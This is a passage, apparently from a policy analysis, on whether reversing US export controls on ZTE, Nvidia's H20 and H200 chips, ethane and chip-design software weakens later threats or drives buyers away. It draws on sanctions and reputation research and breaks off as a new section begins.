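The argument holds only if relief is cheap, and ZTE's was expensive. The $1 billion it paid to get the ban lifted was about 20 times its yearly spending on compliance. On those figures alone, compliance was worth the cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a ban by more than five percentage points. The lost sales and the $400 million in escrow strengthen the case for compliance. A settlement can also include inspections and a suspended penalty, whereas BIS has little further leverage over a firm it has banned permanently.

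The H20's Chinese buyers got relief while conceding almost nothing, but no one had asked them to change their conduct, so the reversal couldn't have made them comply less. The argument that reversals weaken later threats is therefore much stronger if the target is Beijing, which faced demands and got relief while conceding little. The argument also assumes that targets judge Washington by how it treated others, an assumption political scientists have tested on other sanctions.

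Fixed rules also have a drawback, because officials sometimes impose controls that they ought to lift. BIS was right to drop the 2025 controls on ethane, for example. The chip bills don't cover ethane, but their thresholds could go out of date too. Khawam warns that a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it because laws are hard to repeal. He cites a defence law for 1999 in which Congress classed commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress did not let the president return them to the Commerce Department's control until 2013.

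The January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act tried to allow for this. It let the Commerce Department change the thresholds starting two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI, provided that other agencies agreed, Congress had 30 days' notice and the change would not harm national security. Khawam would prefer notice and review for the most advanced chips too, instead of a flat ban. That would make it easier to correct mistakes, but also easier for a president to sell relief from the controls.

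Congress could instead let officials relax a control on technical grounds but forbid them from relaxing it in exchange for money or trade concessions. The 2018 ban on licence fees was a narrow version of this rule, and the administration avoided it by using a tariff.

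## The view that negotiable controls give leverage

Officials in both Trump administrations have valued export controls as leverage, which a law against trading them for money or concessions would take away. On 7 June 2018, the day ZTE signed the settlement that would end its ban, Wilbur Ross said on television, "We still retain the power to shut them down again" (Bloomberg, *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine to Get Back*, 2018). In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban "a negotiating chip" that Washington had used in its talks with Beijing.

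Defenders of negotiable controls make three arguments. The first is that Washington can trade relief for concessions. The second is that giving relief to a target that complies makes other targets more willing to comply. The third is that Chinese developers who keep buying American chips will continue to need them, while Huawei loses customers. A reversal can serve one of these aims and hurt another. The H20 ban may have given Bessent something to trade, but it also interrupted the sales that were supposed to keep developers dependent.

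### Buying concessions with relief

Ross had a good case on ZTE itself. In late May 2018, while officials were still deciding what to do, he said the company was not "in strong negotiating position" with the ban already in force, according to Reuters' *U.S. could seek American compliance officers at ZTE* (2018). Two weeks later, ZTE agreed to remove its senior leadership and admit compliance staff chosen by BIS. ZTE would have had no reason to agree to these terms if BIS could never lift the ban.

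Evidence that Beijing gave anything in return for the relief is harder to find. Bloomberg reported that the ZTE deal made Beijing more likely to approve Qualcomm's $43 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, and shares in both companies rose more than 3 percent. Beijing never approved the purchase, and Qualcomm abandoned it less than two weeks after BIS lifted the ban.

Bessent's statements about the H20 are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 he denied to Congress that there had been a "quid pro quo" with Beijing, and cited the H20 ban as evidence that Washington was tightening its controls. By 15 July he was saying that Washington had used the ban as a bargaining tool in Geneva in May and London in June, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from that month, points out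 that officials had not previously described the ban this way. They may have told Chinese negotiators privately that the ban was negotiable, even while Bessent was publicly denying any such bargain. If they didn't, the ban can't have gained them much, because Beijing would not have known that they were willing to lift it.

In August, Bessent said that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export Deals* (2025). On this view, officials negotiate only over controls they don't need for security, so Beijing has no reason to doubt the others. Rhodium Group similarly distinguishes "transactional" controls, such as the 2025 curbs on chip-design software, from "foundational" ones, such as those on chipmaking machines. This distinction is a weak answer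 to the critics in the case of the H20, because officials cited a security concern, Chinese supercomputers, when they banned the chip.

Trump has stressed the money, defending the H200 sales by saying that the United States would make 25 percent on them, according to Forkast. Forkast also reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million of the chips at roughly $27,000 each. A 25 percent charge on all those orders would have raised about $13.5 billion, while Nvidia's reported sales would bring in about $600 million. Beijing made no concession in either case, and it controlled how much Washington could collect by holding back import permits.

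### The promise inside the threat

When Ross said he could shut ZTE down again, he implied that he wouldn't if it behaved. The reward argument depends on companies believing that promise. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to test how much such promises matter.

The respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, while others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over another island chain, while others read that it had made further demands on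 Vietnam after the deal.

Respondents then acted as policy advisers. They rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to contest the American presence even if the United States gave way. They also chose a response on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows the average change in points, unadjusted for respondents' backgrounds.

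| Detail in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | About 0 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

China therefore gained by keeping its word, without weakening its threat. In the model that adjusts for respondents' backgrounds, a kept deal made them about 13 percent less willing to resist. These effects are modest, but a single kept deal produced them. The respondents were members of the public imagining a dispute over islands, and a company with its own sales at stake may reason differently.

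The experiment supports keeping a bargain with a target that has complied, as BIS did once ZTE had paid. It did not test generous settlements, because no respondent read about a country that lifted a punishment early.

Military superiority also helped China because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. But the median respondent had given the threat only an even chance of being carried out, and Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could backfire where the target already believes the threat. A Chinese chip buyer has little doubt that Washington can cut it off, so a more believable promise might now influence it more than another show of toughness.

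### Pauly's assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that when a government makes its threat more believable, it also makes its promise not to punish a target that complies less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. His evidence comes from pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, where the stakes were much higher than in a dispute over telecoms parts. But the chip bills in Congress create the same problem, because BIS can't promise to lift a ban that Congress has written into law.

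Leaving the decision with the president doesn't solve the problem, because a president who can lift a ban with a social-media post can bring it back the same way.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. One is that it may face more than one demand. Huawei, for example, could have pleaded guilty over its Iranian business and still faced objections to its 5G equipment. Pauly proposes separating the demands so that a target gets some relief for meeting one of them.

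A target may also face more than one authority. If the Senate's 2018 attempt to restore ZTE's ban had succeeded, BIS could not have kept its promise to the company. Pauly argues that whoever makes such a promise has to show that it can stop others from undoing it.

Confessing can also invite further punishment. BIS banned ZTE less than six weeks after the company's lawyers admitted that its letters contained false statements. BIS had already asked for the records, so the lawyers had little choice, but another company might conclude that it should confess as late as possible. Pauly recommends telling the target what the government already knows, so that an admission reveals nothing new.

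### Who earned relief

ZTE paid before BIS lifted the ban, so its relief did follow compliance. But an earlier reprieve had not made the company honest. In April 2018 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) quoted Ross as saying that ZTE had lied when it was first caught, during its reprieve and on probation. When he lifted the ban that July, he pointed to "three interlocking elements", according to Thompson Hine: the suspended ban, the escrow and the compliance team. Under these terms, ZTE had to keep complying for ten years to keep its relief. That is a much better design than a one-off pardon, though it did not make ZTE fully compliant.

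The H20 reversal doesn't fit the reward argument. Nvidia had broken no rule, so it had no conduct to correct, and Washington relented in return for money and a trade bargain. At most, the decision showed that a company may regain lawful business it has lost if its chief executive can meet the president.

The H200 licences fit this view better, because BIS attached conditions to them. In February 2026, Lutnick told a congressional hearing that Nvidia "must live with" detailed terms worked out with the State Department, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). A Chinese company that set up proper export screening could hope to buy a better chip than before. However, Beijing kept most approved buyers from importing more than a few chips, so they gained little from the screening.

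### Keeping developers dependent

Lutnick said in July 2025 that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, but that Washington wanted the Chinese to keep using American technology while they still relied on it, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. They rely on it largely because of software. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has more than 4 million users worldwide, according to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, a commentary for the think tank ECIPE. Huawei's equivalent is less mature, and switching to it takes time and money, so developers who can still buy Nvidia chips have little reason to switch.

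Bessent also worried about other countries. He wanted to avoid "a digital Belt and Road", in which Chinese chips replace American ones around the world. Jensen Huang made a similar case to Congress in December 2026. Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive at Trump's urging, 11 days after announcing his resignation. Huang wrote that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has a financial interest in this argument, though it may still be right.

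The main difficulty is that Chinese developers can't choose freely. Days after Trump approved the H200, David Sacks said that part of the plan had been to take market share from Huawei, "but I think the Chinese government has figured that out" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Four months later, Lutnick told the Senate that Beijing had not let companies buy the chip because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

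In May 2026, Huang said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Beijing was then holding up H200 sales that BIS had approved, so Beijing was at least partly responsible for Nvidia's absence. Huang could reply that earlier American bans had given Beijing its reason to hold up the sales.

The administration's defenses of the sales also conflict. Kessler played down the security risk by telling Congress how few H200s had been shipped. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) disputes that small sales are safe. But if Kessler was right that the sales were too small to matter to China's military, they were also too small to make Chinese developers dependent on US chips, which was the administration's other defense.

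### The sliding scale

Selling older chips to China need not look like a retreat if Washington has said in advance when it will allow their sale. Rhodium Group compares two approaches. Under the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" policy, officials tried to hold China at a fixed level of chip performance while the rest of the world moved ahead. Under a "sliding scale", they would raise the limit as technology improved, so China could always buy some chips but never the most advanced ones.

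Officials have used two tests to justify chip sales to China. In July 2025, Bessent said that Nvidia could sell the H20 if Huawei or another Chinese company already had an equivalent. In December, according to Advisor Perspectives, the administration justified H200 sales partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest. If Huawei made no progress for two years, the limit on what Nvidia could sell would stay the same under Bessent's test but keep rising under a fixed lag, and China could buy chips it couldn't make.

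Bessent's test has the opposite weakness. Rhodium Group points out that the test gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each better Huawei chip would pressure Washington to release a better Nvidia one.

It is also hard to judge whether Chinese and American chips are equivalent. The House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned reports that White House officials had rated a Huawei system called CloudMatrix 384 as highly as one built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei's system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72, so comparing whole systems hides how far behind each Huawei chip is. Supply also matters, and the estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that Rhodium Group cites range from 200,000 AI chips to more than 700,000. An official who wanted to approve a sale could choose whichever comparison supported it.

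If BIS published a formula for the limit and then followed it, raising the limit would not be a meaningful reversal, and Beijing would learn nothing about whether Washington's threats are negotiable. Neither Nvidia decision followed a published formula. Bessent announced his test three months after a ban that officials had said would last "for the indefinite future".

The H200 policy comes closer, but none of BIS's three conditions for those sales includes a lag, and Washington hasn't applied one since. Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers in the first half of 2025. An 18-month lag would have made them available to China by the end of 2026, but they are still off limits.

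A real formula would also undercut the leverage argument. If Beijing knew when a chip would become available, it would have little reason to concede more for it than early access was worth.

### Whose leverage

One test of the leverage argument is whether Washington gained something it had lacked before it imposed the ban. In ZTE's case it did, because BIS got $1 billion and a team of monitors inside the company. The 2025 bargain mostly restored rare-earth supplies that the United States had just lost. Even then, China's Commerce Ministry promised only to "review and approve eligible export applications", while the United States was to lift a series of restrictions, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing kept its licensing system and could slow approvals again at any time.

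China may also have approved a merger as a favour to Washington. The day before Nvidia announced the H20's return, Chinese regulators conditionally allowed Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, to take over the engineering-software company Ansys. Rhodium Group suspects that this was in exchange for American restraint in controlling chip-design software. Both companies are American, so the approval would be a real concession, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

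A defender of the bargain could say that Washington urgently needed magnets in June 2025 and that the H20 was a small concession to make for them. Washington kept its controls on chipmaking machines, which probably matter more. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that Washington was the side under pressure. Wu concludes that China can obtain exceptions to American controls when its leverage is strong. Export Compliance Daily quoted Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, as saying that Beijing had been trying to make the controls negotiable for more than 40 years and had "finally succeeded".

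Fear of Chinese retaliation then affected enforcement. Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time, and at the November meeting Lutnick warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China". Bessent and others replied that China was already doing what Lutnick feared. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

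If the account is right, it may explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the 19 November rule. Bessent said the next day that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Washington eventually acted, so Beijing could not block it. But about six months had passed since Trump first approved a crackdown, and the Commerce secretary was still arguing that it would cost too much.

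## The view that changeable controls drive customers away

In May 2025, BIS restricted the supply of American ethane to Chinese plastics makers that had broken no US rule and of which the US government was asking nothing. Critics and defenders of negotiable controls argue about how a target will respond to a threat, but these buyers could do little except look for other suppliers.

People who worry about such buyers think the buyers believe American threats too readily, and expect that Washington may cut them off at any time, whatever they do. In the earlier calculation, q is then nearly as high as p, so complying makes the buyers little safer. Washington should carry out more threats if firms have stopped believing them, but more bans will drive away more customers if they are leaving because they feel unsafe.

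### The unreliable-supplier argument

Bown made an early version of the argument in May 2020, days before BIS extended its controls to the chips TSMC made for Huawei. He thought the action against ZTE and Huawei might have pushed Beijing into a more aggressive industrial policy, because companies that fear a cut-off have reason to find other suppliers and their government has reason to pay for it. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão had found that uncertainty over tariffs discourages companies from investing and exporting, and Bown worried that uncertain export controls would affect American sellers in a similar way.

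Bown raised the danger that TSMC might replace its American machines to keep Huawei as a customer. TSMC gave up Huawei instead, which suggests that a buyer can distrust a supplier and still find it too hard to replace.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA after the H20 reversal, argued that blanket bans undermine trust and push neutral countries towards other suppliers. She mainly blames the bans, and treats the reversal as a sign that Washington had begun to see the damage. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, puts more of the blame on how Washington used the controls. In *Export Controls: National Security Tool or Industrial Policy Lever?* (2026), he writes that Washington turned them into bargaining chips and a source of revenue, and that they led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. If Rostoum is right, lifting a ban should help, but if the changes themselves are the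 problem, a strict control that stayed fixed might do less harm than a mild one that kept changing.

### When a buyer pays for a substitute

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer would lose 100 in a cut-off but could prevent the loss by spending 30 on building a substitute. It builds the substitute if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30%.

| What the buyer expects | Chance of a cut-off | Average loss | Expected loss | Builds? |
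|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady supply | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No |
| Further bans, after a first one | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Fewer bans, after BIS lifts the first | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| As many bans, but half of them short | 0.4 | 60 | 24 | No |
| More bans, half of them short | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | Yes |

In the third row, the reversal reassured the buyer somewhat, but 0.4 is still above 0.3, so the buyer still builds a substitute. If it has already spent the 30, it can't recover the money when American sales reopen. The American seller then has to compete with a substitute the buyer already owns.

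The fourth row is a problem for the argument. A buyer that has seen BIS lift a ban may expect the next one to be short too. If a short ban costs 20, the average loss falls to 60 and the buyer builds only when the chance of a cut-off is above 0.5. Reversals would then reduce hedging, unless they also made bans more frequent, as in the last row.

### Six weeks without design software

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out a chip and check the design before a factory makes it. In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting their sales to China. It cited an unacceptable risk of military use. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Cadence needed a licence if any party to a sale was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. Under those terms, even a European company's design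 office in Shanghai was affected.

Cadence's letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after announcing its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts for the next quarter and the full year (Synopsys, 2025).

On 2 July, BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect. They had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. Both companies began restoring customers' access, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* and a second Synopsys statement. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025) suggests that the June trade talks led to the withdrawal. A Chinese chip designer could not have predicted the withdrawal date from the military risk BIS had cited.

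The Chinese government kept funding the chip industry after the software returned. It had set up its third national chip fund in May 2024, a year before BIS sent the letters, so they can't have prompted it. The fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and a planned life of 15 years. In 2025 the central government began a new round of spending on AI infrastructure. It is unclear how much of this money went to Chinese design software, or whether the letters increased the amount.

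### Ethane

BIS restricted ethane in the same weeks. It sent a letter to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company, on 23 May and another to its competitor Energy Transfer on 3 June, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. BIS again cited military use and, according to a filing by Enterprise, was concerned about China's "military-civil fusion strategy", Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian industry for its armed forces. On 3 June, BIS told Enterprise that it intended to refuse emergency requests to ship three cargoes totalling about 2.2 million barrels (*BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025)).

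Phil Luck criticized the policy that month in CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025). China was buying nearly half of America's ethane exports, but ethane supplied only 8 to 10 percent of the raw material for China's ethylene, a chemical used to make many plastics. Luck estimated that China would lose at most 5 to 6 percent of its ethylene capacity in the short term. Its newest plants could switch to naphtha, a liquid made from oil. American producers had no other market large enough for the ethane and were losing about $2 million a day in exports.

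Luck was more worried about later sales. He expected Chinese companies to redesign their supply chains so they no longer needed American ethane. He also thought buyers of American natural gas in Japan, South Korea and Europe would wonder whether Washington might cut them off too.

BIS lifted the restrictions on ethane and design software on 2 July. Somasekhar and Freifeld (2025), in *US paves way to resume ethane exports to China amid trade truce*, reported that eight ships were heading for China. Exports from Energy Transfer's terminal at Nederland, Texas, fell from 180,000 barrels a day in May to 101,000 in June, according to RBN Energy, and rose by 63,000 in July.

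In June, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, forecast that the restrictions would reduce American ethane exports by 80,000 barrels a day in 2025 and 177,000 in 2026 if they stayed in place (CleanTechnica, *U.S. EIA Forecasts New Export Licensing Requirements Will Reduce U.S. Ethane Exports*, 2025). Exports instead grew by 19 percent in 2025, to 579,000 barrels a day, and a little more than half went to China (EIA, *Natural gas plant liquids exports reached record highs in 2025*, 2026). China therefore bought at least a quarter more American ethane than in 2024, despite the interruption.

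Chinese buyers had little choice, because some of their plants already ran on ethane and almost no country except the United States can ship it by sea. Past investment can keep a customer buying an American product, just as it can keep one buying a substitute. Wanhua Chemical even shut a plant in June 2025 to convert it from propane to ethane while the restrictions were still in force.

Plants not yet built are a better test of Luck's prediction, and they offer some evidence for it. EIA's *U.S. ethane exports are expected to grow through 2026* (2025) reports that two Chinese projects were delayed after BIS imposed the restrictions and might use naphtha instead of ethane. It also describes shrinking profits and a glut of ethylene products in East Asia, which would also make a company hesitate. If both projects choose naphtha, American sellers could lose those sales for decades because of a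 restriction that lasted less than six weeks.

### The market for AI chips

AI chips are the most important case because China has domestic suppliers and its government wants companies to use them. Estimates of those suppliers' market share vary with what researchers count.

The newsletter ChinaTalk, citing Chinese press reports, said that about 70 percent of the chips China added in 2024 were Nvidia's and 30 percent were Huawei's (*China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*). The investment firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market at 66 percent in 2024 and 54 percent in 2025, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). The market researcher IDC counts the cards each company ships. Khaleej Times (2026) published IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)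 gave those for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Source | What it counts | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ChinaTalk | Chips added, at least 1 million | 70% | 30% |
| 2024 | Bernstein | Share of the AI-chip market | 66% | No figure |
| 2025 | IDC | Cards shipped, about 4 million | 55% | 41% |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | Chips shipped, about 2 million | 34% | At least 47% |

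The 47 percent is the combined share of the five largest Chinese makers. AMD and smaller Chinese companies split the remaining 19 percent, so the total Chinese share is higher. Li (2026) put it above half in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

The fall in Nvidia's share is clear, but the 34 percent figure is hard to interpret. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, but very few H200s had reached the mainland, so most must have been other products, perhaps weaker cards below BIS's limits or smuggled chips. IDC did not say which products it had counted, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

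Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because each of its chips is less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate compares their total output, not their sales in China, but it shows how far Chinese companies are from replacing American chips entirely.

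Many Chinese companies have also hedged by renting computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes most of China's available computing power to domestic companies and to machines that Chinese users reach remotely through cloud services. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia protects itself against an export ban while still using American technology. The rule of 19 November 2026 makes this much harder, which gives the company a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

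### Separating the ban from the reversal

China wanted to make its own chips before any of these reversals. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. A year later it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with information technology among its ten priorities. Some of the growth in Chinese chip sales would have happened even if Washington had never restricted exports.

Government pressure on buyers is another likely cause. Khaleej Times reports that many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". Beijing had also urged companies to avoid the H20. A company under such pressure may buy from Huawei even if it considers Nvidia reliable.

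The timing of Huawei's sales doesn't show whether the H20 ban or its reversal led Chinese buyers to switch. Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The jump came after BIS had banned the H20 and then agreed to license it again. Buyers may have ordered Huawei chips because of the April ban, and Huawei may have needed several months to make them.

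Design software would allow a better test. Researchers would need to know how much individual Chinese chip designers spent on domestic software each month before, during and after the 40 days, and what subsidies they received. They could compare that spending with purchases of Chinese chipmaking machines, since Washington kept its controls on American ones. If spending on domestic software fell back after 2 July while spending on domestic machines kept growing, the ban drove customers away and the reversal brought some of them back. If both kept growing, the reversal may have failed to reassure anyone, or subsidies may have driven both. Data from designers that received no subsidies would help to distinguish the two.

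Even that comparison would not show that a reversal does more harm than a ban left in place. Testing that would require asking buyers, during the ban and again after BIS lifted it, how likely they thought another cut-off was. If their estimates fell, say from 0.6 to 0.4, the reversal would have helped, even though many buyers would still pay for a substitute. A rise would be the best evidence yet for the unreliable-supplier argument.

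Asking buyers outside China would also help, because they receive no Chinese subsidies and never lost their supply. The trade figures so far show little sign that these buyers were frightened. American exports of ethane and similar fuels to India roughly doubled in 2025, although low American prices would have attracted Indian buyers anyway.

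## Do targets judge a threat by how earlier targets were treated?

When BIS lifted ZTE's ban in July 2018, other Chinese companies could have learned how long an American ban lasts and what it costs to end one. Critics of reversals assume that companies and governments draw such lessons, as do people who think reversals drive customers away. Political scientists disagree about how much onlookers learn from other people's disputes. Most of their evidence comes from wars and military crises, and some comes from sanctions.

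### The sceptics

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that a government facing a threat considers whether its opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and gives very little weight to how the opponent behaved in an earlier dispute. Press studied Europe in the 1930s and the Cold War. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), which disputes his conclusion, he found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. Ted Hopf had similarly found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions.

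If Press is right, officials in Beijing would judge the threat of a new chip ban by what it would cost American companies and how China could retaliate, without needing to consider what happened with ZTE.

Jonathan Mercer gives a psychological explanation in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argues that leaders attribute an opponent's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. An adversary therefore sees a government that stands firm as stubborn, but assumes that one that backs down had little choice that time. As a result, a government can get a reputation for toughness among its adversaries, but not one for weakness.

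Mercer's argument, extended to chips, implies that a Chinese buyer would attribute the H20 ban to American hostility and its reversal to a passing trade deal. The buyer would not conclude that American threats were empty, and it would keep looking for other suppliers after the ban ended.

America's record in military crises also suggests that carrying out threats isn't enough to make later ones work. In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), an article for the website War on the Rocks, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reports that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always followed through on threats meant to change a country's behaviour in a crisis. Yet most of the threats it made after the Cold War failed. Saddam Hussein, for example, expected an American attack and still resisted. Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks weak states believe Washington will start a war but doubt that it will bear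 the costs of a long one.

Her distinction also applies to export bans, because a firm can be sure both that BIS will ban it and that the ban won't last.

A target may also resist for reasons unrelated to Washington's record. In the model in Daniel Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, a government finds it harder to win concessions when both sides expect frequent disputes. China has good reason to expect more disputes with the United States.

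### Evidence from military disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press looked too late for evidence that leaders learn from an opponent's past behaviour. By the time a crisis begins, they argue, leaders have already used that behaviour to judge how much the opponent cares about the issue. Leaders then discuss the opponent's interests without mentioning how they reached that judgment.

One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over its colonial possessions rather than fight for them. The Argentines discussed those precedents before the invasion. A historian who read only what they said during the crisis would see that they were convinced Britain didn't care enough about the islands, but might miss that this conviction came from the earlier cases.

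To test for learning more generally, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They gave a country a bad mark if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and reduced the mark by a tenth each year until it disappeared. They then looked at how often other countries started disputes with that country.

| Country's recent record | Chance of a new challenge |
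|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| Same comparison, leaving out the country it had yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, facing a new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else, facing a new challenge over territory | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
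| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

The 60 percent figure is the most relevant, because it measures how onlookers responded. The territorial results suggest that onlookers learn fairly narrow lessons. If export controls work the same way, the H20 reversal did more harm to later threats about chips than to American threats on other subjects. The former officials who wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 feared wider damage.

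Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that these figures show who won earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about a country's resolve. A country that yields may be bad at disputes, and a challenger might see that without knowing its history. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo can partly answer this. They control for military strength, and the effect persists when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time. That rules out lasting weaknesses as the explanation, but a recent weakness could still have led a country to yield and also attracted the next challenger.

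Their own War on the Rocks article cites research on separatist rebels that may be a closer parallel to BIS and the firms it regulates. Governments that make concessions to one group are more likely to face challenges from others. Like a regulator, such a government deals with many parties that want similar things and can see how it treats the others.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model a government in this position. In their model, everyone sees every concession, so giving way in one negotiation immediately changes beliefs in all the others, and the government can't choose to appear tough in only some of them. The territorial results suggest that real observers make more allowance for differences between disputes than those in the model.

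### Sanction threats from 1971 to 2000

Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) comes closer to export controls. He examined American sanction threats between 1971 and 2000 to test whether targets responded to how Washington had treated earlier targets that resisted. He found strong evidence that a target was less likely to give in if Washington had recently backed down from another threat, and somewhat weaker evidence that a target was more likely to give in if Washington had recently imposed sanctions. One possible reason for the difference is that most targets already expected Washington to act, so they learned more from a backdown than from another round of sanctions.

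Katja Kleinberg's dissertation, *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008), suggests how large the effect might be. She scored each threatening government by dividing the number of times it had imposed sanctions by the number of times a target had resisted its threats. A government that always carried out its threats scores 1, one that never did scores 0, and one with no record starts at 0.5.

Her main sample has 275 cases, more than half of them American. In 92 cases, the target gave the threatening government at least some of what it wanted before any sanctions began. The government imposed sanctions in 98 cases and dropped its threat in the other 85. Kleinberg estimates that, with other factors held constant:

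log-odds of a concession = 2.35 × score + a constant

If a government's score falls by 0.25, the odds of a concession (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) fall by about 44 percent. From the sample average of one concession in three threats, the chance of a concession would drop to about 22 percent, with a range of roughly 16 to 29 percent given the statistical uncertainty in her estimate. Allowing for anything peculiar to the United States hardly changes the result.

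Present interests mattered too, as Press would expect. Targets conceded less often when the threatening government depended more on trade with them, since sanctions would also have hurt that government. The evidence gave less support to his argument about power. Governments with a larger military advantage over their targets won fewer concessions, although they may have chosen harder disputes.

The effect of a backdown depends heavily on how long targets remember it. Kleinberg's score weights old and new cases equally, so a single backdown barely affects a government with a long record. If targets have resisted 100 of its threats and it has punished the target in 70 of those cases, one more backdown lowers its score from 0.70 to about 0.69, and the chance of a concession falls by less than half a percentage point. Peterson's result for recent backdowns suggests that targets have shorter memories.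 If so, ZTE's rescue could have mattered a good deal in 2019 and very little by 2026.

Some researchers have looked for this kind of learning and not found it. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) studied countries that resembled a target of American sanctions because they were in the same region or also abused human rights. He found no evidence that their relations with Washington changed afterwards. He acknowledges that he may have measured the wrong thing. A government could quietly change its behaviour without becoming friendlier.

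In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested whether the two sides in a sanctions dispute respond to each other's costs and stakes, as bargaining theory predicts, and found no support for that prediction. If targets pay so little attention to the government threatening them, they are unlikely to study how it treated earlier targets. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers look instead at how officials enforce sanctions law and how companies adjust.

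### Threats that leave no sanction behind

When a threat works, no sanction follows, so sanctions look less effective than they are. Morgan and Kobayashi explain why with a model that Morgan and Anne Miers developed in 1999. The numbers here are invented.

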